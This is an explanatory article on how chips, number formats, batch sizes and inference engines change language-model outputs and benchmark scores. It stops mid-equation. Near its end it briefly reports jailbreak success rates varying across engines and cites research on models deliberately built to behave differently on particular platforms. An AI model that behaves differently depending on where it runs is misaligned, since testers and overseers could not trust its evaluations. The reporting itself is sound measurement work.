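# Which AI capabilities transfer across hardware, architectures and input modalities

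## What is a substrate, and what does it mean for a capability to transfer?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system runs on a particular kind of chip, has a particular network design, and takes input in a particular form, such as typed text, images or speech. Researchers usually test it under one combination of these and report a single score. The problem of transfer across substrates is whether that score would hold under another combination. This matters in practice to people who buy, regulate or study AI systems, because the systems are often used under a different combination from the one tested.

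Anthropic serves its Claude models on NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, under what it calls "strict equivalence standards" in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. It also plans to use AMD's processors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026). Suppose a company with a similar setup tests a new language model on NVIDIA GPUs and finds that it solves 70 percent of a set of mathematics problems. A customer whose request goes to a TPU is then relying on a test run on a different kind of chip. The customer may well be right to rely on it, but that depends on how the change of chip affects the model and on what the 70 percent was evidence of.

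### Substrates and levels

A capability's substrate is what the capability runs in: the chip and its arithmetic, the software that serves the model, the architecture (the design of the network), and the form in which the input arrives. This is a broad definition, and the word has no settled meaning. *A Set of Component Types as a Substrate for Intelligent Systems* (Głażewski, 2025) notes that a substrate is a slice of silicon in semiconductor engineering and the set of brain structures behind a behaviour in neuroscience. It proposes a narrower definition, the set of all types of components that perform elementary functions in a system. Those components are logic gates in a digital computer and neurons in a brain. Their arrangement is classed as organization, not substrate. That definition suits a comparison of brains with computers, but under it an NVIDIA chip and a Google chip are much the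 same substrate, and a change of architecture doesn't change the substrate at all. Testers need the broader definition because a change in any of its four parts can change a score.

The four are different kinds of things, however, since a chip is a physical object and an architecture is a mathematical design. The vision scientist David Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, gave the standard way of sorting them, using a supermarket cash register as his example. What the register computes, and why, is what Marr called its computational theory. The register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total, and returning an item cancels its price. Those conditions uniquely define addition, whatever is inside the register.

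One can also ask how the register adds, which involves a representation for the input and output numbers and an algorithm that gets from one to the other. Most registers use Arabic numerals and add from the right, carrying when a column exceeds nine. Finally, one can ask what physical device carries out the algorithm. A child adding on paper may follow the same steps as the register's transistors. Marr's other example is a tic-tac-toe computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set. It uses the standard algorithm, which cannot lose.

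Marr described the levels as loosely coupled, not independent, so transfer can be harder than the Tinkertoy machine suggests. Roman and Arabic numerals represent the same numbers, but multiplication is much easier with Arabic numerals. Similarly, powers of ten are easy to recognise in Arabic notation, and powers of two in binary. Hardware also affects which algorithms work well. A brain has vastly more connections per unit than a conventional chip, which favours parallel methods. A change in representation or hardware therefore need not alter what a system can compute in principle, but it can alter how easily the system computes it. If a task becomes much harder, a model with limited training and limited time to answer may fail at it.

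In Marr's scheme, the chip belongs to the level of physical implementation, and the form of the input belongs to the level of representation and algorithm. The architecture belongs to that second level too, but it only fixes which operations are available. Training determines the rest, so two models with the same architecture may solve a problem by different methods. Serving software is harder to place. An earlier paper, Marr (1976), *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed four levels, with an extra one between algorithm and hardware "at which an algorithm is committed to particular mechanisms". An inference engine, the program that loads a model and produces its output, does roughly this. For example, it determines the order in which the chip adds up a long sum in the model, and how the sum is split into pieces.

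### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of one. Software splits the input text into tokens and passes them to the network, which transforms them in many successive layers. The layers use the model's weights, often billions of numbers set during training. The weights define the model, and an engineer can copy them to another machine like any other file.

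The last layer yields a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and *T* is a setting called the temperature. Take two tokens with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the higher-scoring token is about 2.7 times as probable as the other. At 0.5 it is about 7.4 times as probable, and as the temperature approaches zero the top token takes all the probability.

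The serving software then picks a token. In greedy decoding, also known as temperature zero, it always takes the most probable one. In sampling, it draws at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding the least likely candidates. Anthropic, for instance, keeps only the most probable words, up to a cumulative probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model calculates new probabilities for the next position. A 300-token answer therefore takes 300 choices, each of which depends on all the earlier ones.

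Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling, but a change in the substrate can still change the output. Suppose a model writing out a sum gives the digit 8 a probability of 0.410 and the digit 6 a probability of 0.400. If a change in the substrate lowers the first by 0.006 and raises the second by the same amount, the software writes 6, and every later token depends on that digit. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how far the probabilities move, how often the movement changes the top-ranked token, and how often a changed token changes the answer. One change may not lead to the next. Across the paper's 802 altered model configurations, the top token changed several times less often than the mathematical limit allows for shifts of that size.

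Many models also write a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before the answer. These steps give the model something to build on, but a 2,000-token derivation also has 2,000 places where a near-tie between possible tokens could fall the other way. A different token doesn't always change the answer, because the model can word a step differently and reach the same result, or notice a mistake and correct it. Anthropic says its evaluations missed a real fault in its serving systems partly because Claude tends to recover from isolated mistakes.

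### Changing the machine, the architecture or the input

People who ask whether a capability depends on its substrate may have any of three experiments in mind, and running one does not show how the others would turn out.

The simplest change of substrate is a change of machine. An engineer copies the weights to another chip, or loads them with different software, and asks the same questions. Both copies have had the same training, so any gap between their scores comes from differences in arithmetic, a software setting or bug, or, if the software samples tokens, chance, rather than from what the copies learned.

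Changing the architecture requires training a new model, because the weights of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, have no corresponding places in a network of another design. A careful study gives both models the same training data, number of weights and computing budget. Even then, each run starts from different random numbers, and the training settings that suit one design may handicap the other, so a score gap between single runs could come from either. When the two models come from different companies, their training data differ as well, and one can learn very little about architecture by comparing them.

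To test transfer across input forms, a researcher keeps the weights fixed and gives one model the same question as typed text and then as a picture or a recording. If the score drops with a picture, the model may have misread it, or it may have read it correctly and reasoned less well from it. Asking the model to transcribe the picture helps distinguish these two causes. In many models, though, an image passes through a component that typed text never enters, so the two forms use different parts of the same weights. The content may also differ slightly, since a diagram shows a layout that a written description can leave out.

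| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference in score can show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip or serving software | Weights, questions, input form, rule for choosing tokens | An effect of arithmetic, settings or faults; chance, under sampling |
| Architecture | At best, training data, model size, computing budget and questions | An effect of the design, mixed with the effects of training settings and random starts |
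| Input form | Weights, machine and, as far as possible, the content of the question | A failure to read or hear the content, or worse reasoning from it |

Quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory, is closest to a change of machine because the model keeps its original training. It does not fit that row exactly, because the weights change slightly. Some of the best evidence on equal scores comes from quantization.

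### Scores and capabilities

A capability is what a system can do across a range of tasks. A score is the result of one test under one set-up, and it depends partly on things unrelated to the system. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports an example from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The test is marked using a filter, which is software that finds the final answer in the model's text. The model's accuracy was 0.232 with one filter and 0.566 with another, although the text was identical. This was one model on one task, so the size of the effect may be unusual. But if the two filters had been used on two different chips, the difference in scores would have looked like a large hardware effect.

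Transfer means that a result holds, within a stated margin, after the substrate changes. What has to hold is open to three readings.

The strictest standard for transfer is identical output, where the model writes the same tokens on both substrates. Engineers want this when they are hunting for a bug or reproducing an experiment. The standard makes most sense for a change of machine under greedy decoding. Two separately trained models will almost never meet it. Under sampling, even one model on one chip will fail it unless the software repeats the same random draws.

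Under a looser definition, a capability transfers if the average scores are equal. Most claims of equivalence rely on this definition, which requires someone to decide how large a difference still counts as equal, but people seldom do. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found that none had set a numerical margin in advance.

Between the two lies the same pattern of successes and failures, where both systems get the same questions right and the same questions wrong. Identical output guarantees an identical pattern, provided the marking does not change, and an identical pattern guarantees an equal score. Neither inference works in reverse. Ten questions are enough to show how far an equal score can be from an equal pattern:

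| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 7 |
| System B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 7 |

Systems A and B both score 70 percent, but they disagree on questions 6, 7, 8 and 9. B gets two of these right that A gets wrong, and gets the other two wrong, so the scores are equal despite four disagreements. That is about as many as chance would produce, since two unrelated systems that each had a 70 percent chance of answering every question correctly would disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 percent of them. Nothing in the table suggests that A and B have anything in common apart from their average score.

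Real comparisons show the same cancellation. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public question-by-question results. The typical rate of disagreement was about five times the typical difference in score. The two scores were exactly equal in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. In a separate experiment, Singh compressed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, by two methods and gave both versions the same 1,000 GSM8K problems. The scores differed by only 0.58 percentage points, but 9.12 percent of the problems were answered correctly by the first version and incorrectly by the second, and 8.54 percent were the reverse. That was the most extreme of eight such cases. These results show that equal scores do not prove equal behaviour, but they all concern compression, so they do not show how much disagreement a new chip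 or architecture would cause.

The average score is enough for a company that wants to know how many support requests a model will resolve, but someone who relies on the model for a particular kind of question also needs the pattern of errors, because the losses may fall on that kind. The pattern is also evidence of the model's method, since, as Marr observed, different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits. He and Tomaso Poggio used such evidence to conclude that the brain did not use their first algorithm for stereo vision. Two architectures with equal scores and different errors probably use different methods, so there is less reason to expect them to score equally on a task that nobody has tried. The comparison needs a baseline, because a model that samples its tokens will give different answers from one run to the next. Only disagreement beyond that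 amount is evidence that the substrate made a difference.

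## Why can the same model give different answers on different chips?

A chip can't store most numbers exactly, so it rounds them. Two chips may round the same calculation slightly differently, and occasionally the difference changes which token a model outputs next. This can happen even with identical weights and greedy decoding.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Language models run mostly on floating-point numbers, the binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, a fraction that holds its significant digits, and an exponent that sets its size. Extra fraction bits make the steps between neighbouring numbers finer, and extra exponent bits widen the range. Three formats matter most here:

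| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Gap between 1 and the next number | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1/128, about 0.0078 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 1/1,024, about 0.00098 | 65,504 |
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 | about 0.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

BF16, a common number format for running language models, covers nearly the same range as FP32 in half the memory, but the numbers it can represent are further apart. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which becomes exactly 1 in both BF16 and FP16.

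If a chip rounds after every addition, the order of the additions can change the total. For example, adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16 can give either 1.0 or about 1.0078. The first BF16 values from 1 upward are 1, 1.0078 and 1.0156, and anything less than halfway to the next value (about 0.0039) rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half a step, so adding 1.0 gives about 1.0078. If the chip starts with 0.0016 + 1.0, the result rounds to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 doesn't change it because that is also less than half a step. In FP32 both orders give about 1.0043, but order can still affect other sums. The sum of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, for instance, differs in its last bits depending on the order.

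### Why the order changes

Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which each output number is a sum of many products, often thousands. To save time, a kernel (a small program that carries out one such operation on a chip) may split a long sum into pieces, add up the pieces in parallel on different cores, and combine the partial sums. The fastest way to split the sum depends on the chip, so different chips often add the same numbers in different orders.

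Some of the differences come from the circuits themselves. Modern GPUs have special units for multiplying small matrices, and their makers don't document exactly how these units add. In *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026) worked this out for several AMD chips by feeding them carefully chosen numbers. With FP16 inputs, the MI100 adds four products to the running total exactly and rounds once at the end. The newer MI250 adds the products in pairs and rounds after each addition. The MI300X, newer still, takes eight products at a time and, when aligning them, drops any bits beyond the 24th binary place.

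These rules can give different answers even when adding three numbers. Suppose the running total is 2⁻²⁴ and the unit adds two products, 1 and 2⁻²⁴. The MI100 gets 1 + 2⁻²³, which is correct. The MI250 gets exactly 1, because each of the small numbers is half an FP32 step and is lost in rounding. NVIDIA's chips also differ from one generation to the next. Khattak and colleagues conclude that software can't make these units' results match across devices.

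The number of chips can also affect the answer. When an engine spreads a model over several GPUs, each GPU computes part of a sum, and the parts are then combined in a step called an all-reduce. Moving from two GPUs to four regroups the additions. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities generally varied more with four GPUs than with two on NVIDIA's L40S, but the pattern was inconsistent on the A100.

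Servers also process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects how the engine runs its kernels. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traced several ways this happens. In attention, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, the number of pieces the kernel splits the earlier text into depends partly on the batch. The all-reduce switches methods according to how much data the batch sends. In mixture-of-experts models, where each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, the kernel takes its settings from a table according to the number of tokens in the batch. Other users' requests only change how the chip groups the additions, and no information leaks from one user's request to another's.

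The grouping of additions can change even when a request runs alone. Engines often save their work on text they have processed and reuse it when the same text comes up again. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines this reuse with requests sent one at a time. Reuse changes how many of the request's tokens the model processes in one pass, which can change the output.

### Batch size or random timing?

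Engineers have long known that a model at temperature zero may answer the same question differently from one day to the next, even on the same server. A common explanation was that each core adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on timing.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that outputs vary mainly because servers process different numbers of requests together, not because kernels add numbers in order of arrival. The kernels that run a language model almost never add numbers that way. When the lab multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. But when it multiplied a single row by a matrix, first on its own and then as one of 2,048 rows, the two results for that row differed. A server that receives exactly the same set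 of requests will therefore return the same outputs, but an individual user still sees variation because they can't control what other people send at the same time. The lab expects the same effect on TPUs and CPUs.

The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

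To fix this, the lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, the kernels use one configuration for every batch, which reduces speed by about 20 percent. Attention is harder to make batch-invariant. A kernel normally chooses the number of pieces to keep the chip busy, and might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250. The lab fixed the size of a piece instead, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same. This is strong evidence for the lab's explanation, since nothing about the timing of the cores had changed.

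Xin and colleagues confirmed the effect on a larger set of questions. They gave two models GSM8K's 1,319 test problems at three levels of server load, from eight requests at a time to all of them at once. Changing the load altered the text of 790 answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B and 484 from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. When they switched on the batch-invariant mode of the SGLang inference engine, the load did not affect the text.

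The main objection to this remedy has been that it is slow. In the lab's own test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the best version of its kernels. *LLM-42* (2026) points out that a single user who needs repeatable output can slow everyone else down, because the whole batch has to use the slower kernels. In one of its tests, throughput fell by 56 percent. Xin and colleagues have since reduced the slowdown with a method that keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the few settings that depend on the batch. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the engines' standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' own deterministic modes.

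None of this makes different kinds of chip produce the same outputs. Outputs match only within one deployment, with the same model, type of GPU and settings. *CoRun* (2026) describes other kernels that keep the order of addition fixed when the number of GPUs changes, but the chips' circuits still differ.

### Where the error enters

The worked example above is unrealistic in one respect, because it rounds to BF16 after every addition. In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, a study led from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) examined the instructions that an NVIDIA A100 executes when it runs a language model. They found that most of the important kernels take in 16-bit numbers, do their arithmetic in FP32, and round the result to 16 bits only when they store it for the next kernel.

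The study separates the two kinds of error as follows. Let *F*(*x*) be the exact result of an operation, *F*ₚ(*x*) the result that the kernel computes, and *Q* the rounding to 16 bits. Then

*Q*(*F*ₚ(*x*)) − *F*(*x*) = [*Q*(*F*ₚ(*x*)) − *F*ₚ(*x*)] + [*F*ₚ(*x*) − *F*(*x*)]

where the left-hand bracket is the error from cutting the result back to 16 bits and the right-hand bracket is the error in the arithmetic. To measure them, Zhu and colleagues compared ordinary BF16 kernels with versions that did all their internal arithmetic in full FP32 but still rounded their inputs and outputs. The error from cutting back was far larger in almost every kernel. Attention was the exception, because it also rounds some numbers partway through.

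They conclude that the trouble is "strictly a kernel boundary problem", which seems slightly too strong. If two chips computed exactly the same FP32 result, they would also round it to the same BF16 number, so the order of addition must first make the FP32 results differ slightly. Rounding usually hides that difference, but it can also enlarge it. If one chip gets 1.0039062 and another gets 1.0039064, the results fall on either side of the halfway point between two BF16 numbers, so the first rounds to 1 and the second to 1.0078. The gap is now almost 40,000 times as large.

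Each layer then passes on the error it receives and adds some of its own. Attention also brings in errors from the numbers the model has stored for earlier tokens. In Qwen3-14B, one of the five models in the study, the average squared error grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer. Some layers contributed much more than others, but correcting only the worst one or two would not have kept the answers the same, because even one percent of the final error was enough to change them.

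### The threshold for a changed answer

Under greedy decoding, an error matters only if it changes which token comes out on top. Say the two leading tokens have scores *z*₁ and *z*₂, with *z*₁ the higher, and rounding shifts the scores by *e*₁ and *e*₂. The model writes the other token only if

*e*₂ − *e*₁ > *z*₁ − *z*₂

When the gap between the scores of the top two tokens is wide, the error has no effect on the choice. Zhu and colleagues tested this by running models on 200 medical exam questions and varying the number of fraction bits kept between kernels. Few answers changed while the total error was small, but the share of changed answers rose steeply once the error passed a certain level. The models became almost fully stable with far fewer than the 23 fraction bits of FP32. No single threshold applies to every question, because the gap varies. Many of the answers that still changed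 at high precision came from questions on which the model had wavered between options or failed to reach a conclusion.

In the main test, the models answered 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions on an NVIDIA A100, an NVIDIA H100 and an AMD MI300X. The flip rate is the percentage of final answers that differed from those the same model gave when running in FP32 on an H100. Zhu and colleagues report one average over the three chips for each model because the numerical error was nearly the same size on all three. HEAL, in the last column, is the remedy they propose.

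| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | HEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.70% | 4.90% | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.03% | 3.84% | 0.01% | 0.07% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.18% | 4.50% | 0.00% | 0.07% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.53% | 3.82% | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 13.90% | 6.03% | 0.01% | 0.07% |

The 8.03 percent for Qwen3-14B in BF16 is how often BF16 runs disagree with an FP32 run. An A100 and an MI300X both running BF16 may well disagree with each other less often than that. Two chips that both match the reference on a question also match each other, so the share of questions they disagree on can't exceed the sum of their flip rates. Low flip rates therefore put a tight limit on differences between chips. With HEAL, any two of the three chips can disagree on at most about 0.3 percent of questions.

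Running everything in FP32 would be the simple solution, but it is very slow, because the fast matrix units in these chips are built for 16-bit inputs. HEAL gets most of the extra precision out of the 16-bit units. It splits each number that enters a matrix multiplication into a main part and a small remainder, both in FP16, multiplies them separately and adds the results. For attention, it stores numbers as 16-bit integers with a shared scale, which wastes fewer bits than a floating-point format. Between kernels, it keeps the main results in FP32. The table gives the time per output token for Qwen3-14B, in milliseconds, with the multiple of the BF16 time in brackets:

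| Chip | BF16 | Full FP32 | HEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA A100 | 108.2 | 1,332.3 (12.3×) | 235.5 (2.2×) |
| NVIDIA H100 | 41.7 | 546.5 (13.1×) | 91.7 (2.2×) |
| AMD MI300X | 55.4 | 243.2 (4.4×) | 116.9 (2.1×) |

Doubling the time per token is still expensive for a company that serves millions of users. A lighter version of HEAL takes at most 1.17 times as long as BF16 and lowers the flip rate to between 1.2 and 2.4 percent. Both versions make the final answer unlikely to change, but neither guarantees identical text.

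### How one token changes a chain of thought

Yuan and colleagues give an example of a near-tie. In one BF16 run, the model gave the token "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, so it wrote "know". In a run with a different set-up, "have" got 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, so it wrote "have". After that, even a perfectly precise computer would have continued the two answers differently, because one began "I know" and the other "I have".

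Such narrow gaps are common in models trained to reason at length. Yuan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on 500 mathematics problems under 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. In BF16, the text diverged on 99.6 percent of the problems, after about 65 tokens on average. In FP16, it diverged on 86 percent, after about 395 tokens. In FP32, it diverged on fewer than 6 percent, and much later. The length of the BF16 answers to a given problem typically had a standard deviation of about 2,800 tokens across set-ups, compared with about 53 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't produce such long reasoning.

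Most of these differences in text don't change the final answer. In the experiment by Xin and colleagues, server load changed the text on 790 GSM8K problems but the final answer on only 33 of them. Accuracy was 93.7 percent at the lowest load and 93.9 and 94.0 percent at the higher ones. Accuracy can also stay the same when many answers change. Zhu and colleagues tested a compressed copy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on 1,273 medical questions, running the same compressed weights in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and in FP32. The answer changed on 14.53 percent of the questions, or about 185 of them, but accuracy was 72.43 percent both times.

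The likely reason is that the model rates two continuations about equally at a near-tie, and rounding is no more likely to select the worse one. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of reaching the right answer from either continuation, independently. The chance of a change from right to wrong is then 16 percent, the same as from wrong to right, so the expected score stays the same. Some changes replace one wrong answer with another and don't affect the score.

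If this is right, more precise arithmetic should make a model more consistent but no better at its tasks. Zhu and colleagues found roughly this when they compared Qwen3-14B in BF16 with the same model under HEAL. It scored 95.6 percent both ways on mathematics problems, and on a general knowledge test it scored 89.72 percent in BF16 and 89.81 percent under HEAL. It scored five points higher under HEAL on a coding test, but the test had only 167 problems, so a gap of that size could easily be chance.

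The argument depends on the errors being small and unbiased. Khattak and colleagues found a bias in the MI300X, which rounds certain intermediate sums down instead of to the nearest value. This rounding happens at the 24th binary place or beyond, while BF16 keeps only seven binary places for numbers near 1, so the effect on a BF16 model should be negligible. A software fault, however, can push the errors in one direction and lower the score on every test. Unbiased changes cancel out only on average, and on a competition test with 30 problems, a single changed answer moves the score by 3.3 percentage points.

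## How much do benchmark scores change with the chip and the serving software?

Rounding should hardly affect a model's average score over many questions, but many published scores come from a single run on a short test. Serving software can also lower scores through faults or hidden settings. In controlled experiments with the same weights, the gap between the best and worst setup has ranged from less than 0.1 to more than 16 percentage points.

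### One model, twelve NVIDIA set-ups

Yuan and colleagues tested four models on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, using greedy decoding and the vLLM inference engine. Only the two DeepSeek models reason at length before answering. The table below gives the standard deviation of each model's 12 scores on each benchmark, in percentage points. AIME 2024 is an American mathematics competition, MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench is a programming test.

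| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 | LiveCodeBench (easy), BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 | 1.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 | 2.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 1.00 |

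AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and a standard deviation of 9.15 points is less than three problems. For 12 scores to have that standard deviation, the highest and lowest must be at least 17.5 points apart. Because scores on this test change in whole problems, the gap between the best and worst set-ups must be at least six problems, or 20 points. Two researchers who each ran the model once, on different set-ups, could therefore have published very different results for the same weights.

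The same model's scores on MATH500 had a standard deviation of only about one point, so the nine-point difference does not mean that a change of GPU can alter its mathematical ability by that much. Most of the gap in variation between the two tests is due to their length. Random variation in a percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so it should be about a quarter as large on 500 problems as on 30. MATH500 is probably also easier for this model, which would leave fewer problems where one token decides the outcome.

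Yuan and colleagues also looked at GPU type, GPU count and batch size separately, and found no clear pattern in how much accuracy varied. On AIME 2024, for example, the standard deviation of the DeepSeek-Qwen model's accuracy across batch sizes rose from 3.33 points with two L40S GPUs to 13.47 with four, but fell from 5.78 with two A100s to 5.09 with four. Each standard deviation comes from only three scores. Token probabilities varied slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S in nearly every comparison, but this is a difference in stability, not accuracy.

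A tester who uses sampling instead of greedy decoding can average many runs. Yuan and colleagues did this at a temperature of 0.7 on six set-ups that differed in GPU count and batch size. In BF16, the standard deviation of the DeepSeek-Qwen model's AIME score across the set-ups was 1.72 points when they averaged 16 runs per set-up and 0.37 when they averaged 64. For the DeepSeek-Llama model, it fell from 1.51 to 0.88. FP32 helped less than it did under greedy decoding. At 64 runs, the DeepSeek-Qwen model's scores varied more in FP32 (0.74) than in BF16, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the small number of problems and the randomness of sampling. They advise testers either to sample many times and report the average with error bars, or to use greedy decoding in FP32.

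### Five inference engines on one chip

All of these runs used the same inference engine. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) instead kept the chip fixed and changed the engine. They ran five models on one NVIDIA H100 with vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, and used Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. Everything ran in FP16 with greedy decoding, one request at a time. They prepared the full text of each prompt themselves so that the engines would not format it differently.

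The next table shows the gap, in points, between the highest and lowest of the six scores. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA Verified tests factual knowledge.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 3.19 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 5.14 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 2.57 | 0.38 |
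| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 5.71 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 5.71 | 1.37 |

Many of the gaps on GPQA are hard to interpret because each question is worth half a point, so a four-point gap is only eight questions. GSM8K is much longer, and three of the models scored almost the same on it with every engine, but the other two had gaps of 10 and 16.6 points. Both did worst on Ollama. The DeepSeek model's final answers on Ollama differed from the reference on 27 percent of the problems.

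Pape and colleagues traced most of this to two hidden defaults. The first is a start token, which some models use to mark the beginning of a text. Ollama added one to the prompt even when set to leave the prompt unchanged, and LMDeploy did so for the DeepSeek model. The correct format for these models already includes a start token, so they presumably received two. Removing the extra token on Ollama raised the Llama model's GSM8K score by 8.34 points and the DeepSeek model's by 7.35. On LMDeploy, the DeepSeek model gained 4.70 points. Qwen3 4B doesn't use a start token, and the fault didn't affect it.

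The second default was a repetition penalty of 1.1 on Ollama. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have recently appeared, to discourage repetition. In the usual version, the engine divides a positive score by the penalty, so a token with a score of 20 drops to 18.2 and becomes about six times less probable relative to the others. Turning the penalty off raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 11.67 points and the Llama model's by 1.67, but did not change Qwen3 4B's. The penalty probably did so much harm because mathematical working has to repeat the same numbers and symbols. Pape and colleagues tested the two corrections separately. For the DeepSeek model on Ollama, the gains add up to 19 points, which is more than the whole gap, so the two faults must have made it fail some of the same problems.

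They then repeated the GSM8K test on NVIDIA's L40, which has a different design from the H100. Accuracy is in percent:

| Engine | DeepSeek 7B, H100 | DeepSeek 7B, L40 | Llama 3.1 8B, H100 | Llama 3.1 8B, L40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transformers | 78.47 | 78.01 | 84.23 | 83.93 |
| llama.cpp | 78.24 | 78.24 | 84.15 | 84.00 |
| LMDeploy | 73.54 | 73.31 | 84.53 | 84.76 |
| Ollama | 61.87 | 61.71 | 74.30 | 73.31 |
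| SGLang | 78.24 | 78.92 | 84.23 | 83.62 |
| vLLM | 78.32 | 78.54 | 83.85 | 84.08 |

Changing the engine on the L40 moved the DeepSeek model's score by up to 17.2 points. Changing the chip while keeping the engine moved both models' scores by less than one point, sometimes up and sometimes down. This is good evidence that the large gaps came from software, though it covers only one test and two chips from the same maker.

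Once LMDeploy stops adding the start token, the DeepSeek model scores 78.24 on the H100 with that engine, and the scores from all engines except Ollama are within a quarter of a point of each other. The engines still disagree on some individual questions because they do their arithmetic differently. Pape and colleagues switched off several speed optimizations one at a time, including the reuse of work on earlier text. This changed accuracy by at most about one point on GSM8K and by at most 3.54 points, or seven questions, on GPQA. None of the optimizations consistently raised or lowered scores.

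Even so, differences this small can change which of two similar models comes out ahead. With the reference engine, Qwen3 4B beat the DeepSeek model on GPQA by 35.86 percent to 33.33. With LMDeploy, it lost by 35.35 to 35.86, a difference of one question. The cause seems to be how LMDeploy handles exact ties. When two tokens have the same score in FP16, the reference engine always picks the one that comes first in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy picks whichever one a parallel search returns. After Pape and colleagues changed LMDeploy to follow the reference rule, Qwen3 4B was ahead again, by 34.85 to 32.32. This was the only reversal in 20 comparisons of model rankings, because most of the models' scores were too far apart for the engine to change their order.

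The engine also affected safety. On JailbreakBench, which tests whether a model can be tricked into complying with harmful requests, the share of attacks that worked on the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. The Llama model resisted nearly all the attacks on every engine. Pape and colleagues traced causes only for GSM8K and GPQA, so it isn't clear how much of the 8.9-point difference came from the same hidden defaults. They also cite security research showing that someone can deliberately build a model to behave differently on particular platforms.

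### Random scatter and systematic loss

A tester can reduce the variation that Yuan and colleagues measured by running the test more times, but no number of runs would have corrected the Ollama scores. If *x̄* is the average score over *n* runs on one set-up, then

*x̄* = *a* + *b* + (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) / *n*

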